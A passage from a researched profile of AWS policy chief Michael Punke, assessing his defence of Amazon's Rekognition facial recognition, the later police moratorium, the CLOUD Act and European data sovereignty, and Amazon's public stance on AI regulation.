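Punke described the score as a measure of how much trust a system places in its own results, which makes it easy to misread as a probability. AWS is more careful elsewhere, warning that even 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. The company's own tests support his threshold, since Wood reported no false matches at 99% against a million images. But Wood did not say how many true matches the software missed at that setting, so the tests don't show the trade-off between false matches and missed ones.

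### The claims about misuse

Punke wrote that AWS had demonstrated in each case that the outside testers did not use Rekognition properly. This is a weak objection to the Congress test. The ACLU used Amazon's default setting, and Amazon's representatives gave two different figures for the setting police should use. The only police agency that Amazon had acknowledged as a customer told Gizmodo that it did not use Rekognition in the recommended way either (Menegus, in *Defense of Amazon's face recognition tool undermined by its only known police client*). A test at the default setting was therefore at least as relevant to policing as one at 99%.

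The objection is stronger against the audit. A system can be bad at classifying gender and good at matching faces, so the 31% error rate does not measure how often Rekognition would misidentify a darker-skinned woman in a police search. In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini gave reasons to care about the result anyway. She said police could use facial analysis for profiling, for example by searching video for people of a certain skin tone. She also cited a government-backed study of 11 commercial facial recognition systems that found them less accurate on darker skin. As for the outdated version, AWS did not make its major improvements until November 2018, so the researchers had tested a version that customers could use at the time.

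Punke also complained that the groups had refused to publish their "training data and testing parameters." The ACLU hadn't trained anything, and it had published the number of photos and the settings. AWS could fairly ask for the photos so that it could repeat the exact test. But Wood had not published the images or error rates behind AWS's gender test, so outsiders couldn't check that test either.

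Punke also claimed that AWS had not received "a single report of misuse by law enforcement" in more than two years. This may well be true, but it is poor evidence that misuse was rare. AWS asks people who suspect abuse to report it, but someone the software wrongly identifies may never learn that police used it. Buolamwini pointed out that US police departments did not report how well their systems performed in practice. AWS could presumably see some of the technical settings customers used, but not whether an officer checked a match before acting on it.

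AWS's policy prohibited illegal uses but only recommended the 99% threshold, so a sheriff who accepted matches at 80% would be ignoring AWS's advice without breaking its rules. Punke treated the ACLU's choice of a low threshold as improper use, but his count of misuse would not include police who did the same.

### A ban or a pause

Punke wrote that new technology should not be "banned or condemned because of its potential misuse." Facial recognition had helped reunite families and rescue trafficking victims, and almost any useful technology can do harm. If its error rate were the only objection, better software and stricter rules would make more sense than a permanent ban.

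However, most of his critics asked for less than that. Snow wanted Congress to halt police use until it had considered the harms and taken steps to prevent them. Buolamwini wanted police to stop adopting the technology until regulations were in place. About 45 AI researchers signed an open letter in March 2019 urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, which would not have affected its other customers. Punke's own guidelines support a pause to some extent, because he thought responsible policing required human review, a high threshold and public reporting, and no federal law specifically required any of these when he wrote.

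Later cases have shown that human review can fail. *A bill to ban federal use of facial*, from debatearguments, cites an ACLU count of at least 14 people whom police in the United States wrongly arrested after trusting a facial recognition match. One of them, Trevis Williams, was eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than the suspect when New York police jailed him in 2025. These cases do not establish that Rekognition was at fault, but they are evidence against relying on an officer to catch the software's mistakes.

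Some opponents would want a ban even if the software never made a mistake. *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (2026), published by Rep. Jayapal's office, includes a statement from India McKinney of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calling government face surveillance "fundamentally harmful" even if it were perfectly accurate. Snow had similarly argued in 2018 that it could discourage people from protesting or practicing their religion. Better accuracy makes this problem worse, because a perfect system could identify everyone at a demonstration. Punke's guidelines offer little protection against this beyond notices and existing constitutional law. A pause was easier to justify in 2019 than a permanent ban, but he did not really answer the case for either in his post.

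### Amazon's pause on police use

Amazon began turning some of the guidelines into contract terms in early 2020. It told shareholders in 2022 that it had consulted police customers and civil society groups before requiring agencies to disclose their use of Rekognition in criminal investigations.

On June 10, 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition, its facial recognition software, for a year. It said it hoped this would give Congress enough time to pass rules (Amazon's *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*). Organizations looking for missing children and trafficking victims could keep using the software. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called the move a reversal of Amazon's long defense of police use. Punke did not sign Amazon's statement.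 The suspension fit his call for national legislation, but he had never suggested that police should stop using the software in the meantime.

Congress did not act, and in May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. Amazon now says the pause applies only to police departments that use face comparison in criminal investigations, which is narrower than the first announcement implied. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found from archived copies of the company's terms that the phrase about criminal investigations first appeared on June 26, 2020, 16 days after the announcement.

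This wording mattered in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory showed that the FBI was using Rekognition. The entry described searching images and video for items such as weapons and explosives, and did not mention facial recognition. Amazon denied breaching the moratorium. The FBI declined to say which features it could use, and Amazon did not directly say whether the moratorium covered federal agencies.

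AWS's service terms, as updated on May 11, 2026, still included the pause, with an exception for missing persons. The terms also set rules for any law enforcement agency that uses face comparison in criminal investigations, probably because some agencies fall outside the pause. A trained person must independently examine the evidence before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties. Agencies must also publicly describe their use of the technology and their safeguards.

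These rules make two of Punke's recommendations, human review and transparency, contractual duties. The terms go further than he did on surveillance. Except in emergencies, an agency must get an independent review, such as a warrant, before it uses Rekognition to follow a specific person for a sustained period. The terms don't include the 99% threshold, which AWS still only recommends.

### Federal law in 2026

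The national law that Punke called for does not exist. Legis1 reported in May 2026 that no comprehensive federal law governed how agencies could use facial recognition, on whom, or how long they could keep the data, although federal use was expanding. *Facial Recognition Technology*, a report for Congress that month, still listed disclosure, testing and accountability as matters for lawmakers to consider (Greene-Sanders, 2026). Existing constitutional and civil rights protections still apply, as Punke called for in his first guideline.

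Representative Ted Lieu and other House Democrats introduced the Facial Recognition Act of 2025 in July 2025. It would address many of the same issues as Punke's proposal, but its requirements would be binding. Police systems would need yearly accuracy tests, agencies would have to log and audit their searches, and those that broke the rules would have to stop using the technology until they fixed the problem, according to PolicyRisk. LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as pending in committee.

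In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey and other Democrats introduced a second bill, which would ban the two main immigration enforcement agencies from using facial recognition. It would also make them delete the data they had already collected, according to Ars Technica's *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (2026). Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed neither bill among enacted laws that August. Markey and Jimmy Gomez, a sponsor of the House bill, were among the 28 members of Congress whom Rekognition had wrongly matched in 2018.

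## Government access to data, and his role in Amazon's AI policy

### The policy job at AWS

Punke joined AWS in February 2017, weeks after leaving Geneva, according to an undated career profile on The Org, a website of company organization charts. The profile contains mistakes, such as crediting him with a Harvard law degree, but the month fits the rest of his record. His manager was Jay Carney, President Obama's former press secretary. Carney ran Amazon's policy and public relations and reported directly to the chief executive (The Org's *Jay Carney*).

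A global public policy chief follows proposed laws in the countries where the company does business, works out how they would affect it, and argues its case to the people writing them. Amazon's job advertisement *Principal, AWS Global AI Public Policy, AWS Global AI/ML Policy* lists duties such as analyzing business risks, running policy campaigns in several countries and writing "coherent global policy narratives". Another Amazon advertisement covers trade and export controls, which is closer to Punke's earlier work as a trade negotiator.

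Carney's policy operation had about 250 people in July 2019, according to SiliconANGLE's *In prime position* (2019). That figure covers all of Amazon, and Punke led only the global work for AWS.

Governments are also some of AWS's biggest customers. The CIA awarded the company a $600 million contract in 2013, and in 2019 AWS was a finalist for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that later went to Microsoft. A European ministry thinking of moving its files to AWS was therefore dealing with a company that was subject to American courts and worked for American intelligence.

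Punke still held the post in August 2025, when he spoke to new students at Montana State University. Both westernmt.news' *‘The Revenant’ Author Michael Punke Addresses MSU Freshmen on Character, Challenges* (2025) and the university's release, which Explore Big Sky ran as *Author Michael Punke to speak at Montana State convocation Aug. 19*, describe the post as his current job. He lived in Missoula at the time. There is no known announcement of a departure or a successor, so he may well still have the job in late 2026, but no dated source confirms it.

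Punke's manager, Carney, left for Airbnb in 2022. David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, later took over public policy for the whole company, and Punke probably moved into Zapolsky's organization.

### The CLOUD Act post

In his second signed post for AWS, in 2019, Punke defended the CLOUD Act, an American law that worried many of AWS's foreign customers. The law grew out of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which bars service providers from disclosing their customers' communications except in certain cases, such as when a judge has issued a warrant. Congress did not specify in 1986 whether a warrant could cover data stored abroad. Microsoft refused to hand over emails it kept in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with the company in 2016. The Supreme Court was still considering the case in March 2018 when Congress settled the question by passing the CLOUD Act.

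Under the Act, a provider served with a warrant must produce the data it controls, even if they are stored on a server in Frankfurt, and no German court has to approve. To get the warrant, investigators must show an American judge probable cause to believe that a crime has occurred and that a particular account contains evidence of it. Before the Act, investigators who could not get the data from the provider usually had to ask the foreign government for help under a treaty, which could take many months.

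In *AWS and the CLOUD Act*, a post on AWS's security blog, Punke called the law a set of "minor updates" that should not change how customers use the cloud. He argued that other countries already did much the same. French courts had long let police obtain data held abroad if they could reach it from a computer in France, and Britain had passed a law in February 2019 that let its police order overseas companies to hand over data.

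He also argued that the Act applies to foreign companies as well as American ones. It covers any foreign provider with an office or subsidiary in the United States, he wrote, and American courts had even claimed jurisdiction over foreign websites because Americans used them. He was right that a US warrant can reach many European cloud companies. But it generally cannot reach a provider that does no business in the United States, and AWS, as an American company, will always be within reach. His argument therefore gives customers who are mainly worried about American jurisdiction little reason to choose AWS, though it does give them a reason to check European suppliers carefully.

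Punke partly overstated the legal safeguards. He wrote that investigators need a warrant to compel a provider to hand over data. They do need one for content, such as the text of an email, but under the 1986 law they can get a customer's name and address with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's approval in advance. AWS's current explanation, *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act*, limits the claim to content.

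He then said that AWS lawyers check whether each request would violate American law, the law of the country where the data are, or the customer's rights. They take any objections to the agency, which "frequently results in them withdrawing their request", and if that fails the company is willing to go to court. Punke also promised that AWS would continue to notify customers before disclosing their content. AWS now says it will do so when legally permitted. This qualification matters because American judges can order a provider not to tell the customer.

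Punke wrote that the CLOUD Act recognizes a provider's right to challenge requests that conflict with another country's laws. The right is weaker than he made it sound. The Act created a procedure for such challenges, but it covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States under the Act. No country had one when he wrote. Britain signed the first in October 2019, and Australia signed one in 2021. If obeying an American warrant would break German law, the provider has to rely on an older doctrine, under which the judge weighs both countries' interests and can still enforce the warrant.

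### The European objection

The EU's data protection authorities reviewed the CLOUD Act in July 2019. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court order normally justifies sending personal data abroad only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The authorities concluded that a CLOUD Act warrant alone did not usually give a company legal grounds to comply. A company that received one could therefore have to break either European or American law.

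European critics argue that a provider under US jurisdiction cannot promise never to give customers' data to the American government, even if it rarely does so. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a Microsoft France executive testifying under oath, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American government without French approval. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

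AWS is in much the same position. It says that, as of June 2025, it had not disclosed any enterprise or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting the figure in 2020. That is a good record, but it excludes individual customers' content and account records, and it does not rule out future disclosures. AWS also concedes the critics' main point by saying that it will disclose the minimum necessary if it has exhausted its objections, is still under a binding order and is technically able to comply.

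The Justice Department's rules make such disclosures less likely. Guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to ask a company directly for its data before going to its cloud provider, except in special circumstances. Since May 2023, prosecutors who know the evidence is abroad have also needed approval from the department's international office before seeking an order against a provider. But these are internal policies that a future administration could change without going to Congress.

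Technical safeguards are a better answer to the critics. If a customer encrypts its files and keeps the keys where AWS cannot get them, a warrant served on AWS produces only unreadable data. Punke mentioned this briefly in 2019. AWS has since emphasized its Nitro System more. This is hardware and software designed to stop even AWS staff from seeing data while a customer's programs process it. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design. These protections don't cover every service. AWS says that "many" of its core services give operators no access and that most support keys it cannot reach, so customers have to choose their services carefully to benefit.

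### The European Sovereign Cloud

On January 15, 2026, AWS opened a separate cloud for European governments and companies with sensitive data. According to Amazon (2026), the European Sovereign Cloud runs from Brandenburg, Germany, has no critical dependencies outside the EU and could keep working indefinitely if it lost contact with the rest of the world. Only EU residents operate it. In an emergency, its authorized staff can use their own copy of the source code. Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in the German part of the project.

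Amazon also set up a German parent company with three subsidiaries, led by EU citizens who must follow European law. A five-member advisory board has two independent members, one of them a retired French general, and three Amazon employees. One of the employees, Stéphane Ducable, heads AWS public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Punke has no stated role in the arrangement.

This deals well with the European fear that Washington could order AWS to switch off a customer, because local staff with their own systems and code could probably keep the service going. It is less certain to solve the CLOUD Act problem, because Amazon still owns the German companies and American courts have often found that a parent controls documents its subsidiary holds. Amazon's lawyers could make a serious argument that nobody outside the EU has operational control and that the German directors would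 be breaking the law if they complied. No American court is known to have ruled on that argument for this cloud. Punke himself pointed out in 2019 that setting up a company abroad does not by itself put it beyond American jurisdiction, which now weakens Amazon's case.

Several European officials welcomed the launch. Claudia Plattner, head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said her agency was contributing to the design and would closely monitor the sovereignty features. Other customers want to rely less on American providers. ITPro's *Responsibility and innovation are not opposites* reported that 60% of British IT leaders surveyed by the cloud company Civo said their government should cut its use of US cloud services. Civo sells a British alternative, so it had an interest in that result.

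### The transatlantic privacy framework

The dispute over European data concerned intelligence surveillance as well as police warrants. In July 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement that thousands of companies used to send personal data to the United States. In the case, known as Schrems II after the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court found that American intelligence agencies' surveillance powers went too far and that Europeans had no adequate way to challenge them.

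The United States and the European Union agreed in principle on a replacement in March 2022. Punke welcomed it the next month in *AWS welcomes new Trans-Atlantic Data Privacy Framework*, a post on AWS's security blog. Under the agreement, the United States would limit intelligence gathering to what was necessary and proportionate and create a new way for Europeans to complain. Punke committed AWS to seeking certification under the framework so that it could receive European data on those terms.

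Customers could still transfer data after the 2020 ruling under EU-approved standard contract terms, but they had to assess the risks of each transfer themselves. The framework would simplify those assessments, though Punke did not claim that AWS's European business depended on it. His support for the framework follows from his earlier work in Geneva, where American negotiators wanted trade rules that would stop governments from blocking data at the border. The arrangement he supported in 2022 was narrower. It accepted European privacy law and was meant to satisfy it.

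Punke wrote before there was a legal text. The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national regulators, also saw the American commitments as positive, according to the law firm Hunton. Tech Monitor reported doubts about whether Europeans would find the complaints system practical, and a lawyer it interviewed expected the drafting to take a long time.

The European Commission did not adopt the framework until July 10, 2023. By then, President Biden had ordered the new limits on surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the Commission's decision, arguing among other things that the review court was not independent. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025, and he appealed the following month.

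The framework has therefore done better than Privacy Shield's critics expected, but its safeguards are weaker than when the Commission approved it. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an American body the framework relies on to check the intelligence agencies. The General Court judged the framework as it stood in 2023, so its ruling did not settle whether the later changes matter.

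### Who speaks for Amazon on AI

Other Amazon executives have made most of the company's public case on AI regulation since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Zapolsky, the most senior of the policy staff, spoke at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, according to Amazon's list of his engagements. Shannon Kellogg leads AWS policy across the Americas, and his team's work includes AI (George Mason University's *Shannon Kellogg*). Sasha Rubel heads AI policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and told AI Magazine's *The AI Interview* (2026) that AI was developing faster than the rules governing it. Quint Simon, who leads AWS policy in Asia-Pacific and Japan, discussed AI regulation in Analysys Mason's *Navigating public policy and innovation with Quint Simon of AWS*. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, warned in October 2026 that local opposition to data centers threatened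 America's lead in AI, as Amazon promised more than $1 billion for the communities that host them (Bishop (2026), in *Amazon pledges $1B to data center communities*).

They agree that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI and leave low-risk uses mostly alone. Zapolsky said in 2024 that legislators should identify "the bad thing you're trying to stop" and work backward from there, according to TechTarget's *Amazon weighs in on AI regulation*. He accepted that decisions about health, safety and civil rights need great care, but thought it was a mistake to regulate risks that did not exist yet. In an unsigned 2024 statement, Amazon asked for federal rules that vary by sector instead of a patchwork of state laws. It also supported the voluntary safety commitments the White House had negotiated with AI companies. Rubel wants simpler rules that match across countries, and cites a survey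 for AWS in which 68% of EU organizations did not understand their obligations under the EU's AI Act.

This approach works best when the harm comes from a recognizable use, such as a bank using software to turn down loans. It works less well for a general-purpose model with many kinds of customers, because the model may have a dangerous ability before anyone has chosen a use for it. Zapolsky's warning about regulating too early is reasonable where the danger is vague, but waiting until a severe harm has occurred could allow great damage. The company's approach resembles Punke's facial recognition guidelines, which also put most of the duties on users, but the resemblance does not show that he wrote its later AI policy.

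### Punke's own appearances

Punke has continued to speak at policy events, though little of what he said is available. A French economics forum listed him as a speaker in 2019. He also had a participant profile for the December 2022 digital ministerial of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, but the profile gives no session or remarks. At that meeting, governments adopted a declaration on when police and intelligence agencies may obtain personal data from companies. Punke had endorsed the OECD's work on this in his April post. Asia Tech x Singapore also lists him in a session on creating a "new digital compact".

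The event closest to AI safety was an invitation-only AWS meeting in Singapore on May 30, 2024. Asia Tech x Singapore's *AWS AI Safety for Business Roundtable* (2024) lists Punke as the only speaker in an hour-long session on putting AI safety into practice. The organizers used "AI safety" to mean the steps a business, especially a small one, should take to assess and reduce the risks of using AI. They worried that uncertainty would lead companies to delay adopting AI. The rest of the program included a tool that summarizes doctor-patient conversations and another that helps children rewrite folktales.

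AWS used the meeting to launch a group for Singapore businesses using generative AI. Amazon's announcement says that "risks do not lie in the AI system itself" but in how people apply it. Many researchers who study advanced AI would disagree, because they worry that a system could pursue goals its developers never intended, whatever its users wanted. The announcement quotes Priscilla Chong, AWS's manager for Singapore, and does not mention Punke, so the sentence can't be taken as his view.

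No text or recording of his Singapore remarks is known, nor is any statement by him on AI alignment, loss of human control or the risks of the most advanced models. His author page on the AWS Security Blog lists only the CLOUD Act and privacy framework posts. He may have spoken about these risks in private or at the roundtable. His public silence is most likely because Amazon gave the subject to other people, and it is weak evidence of his views.
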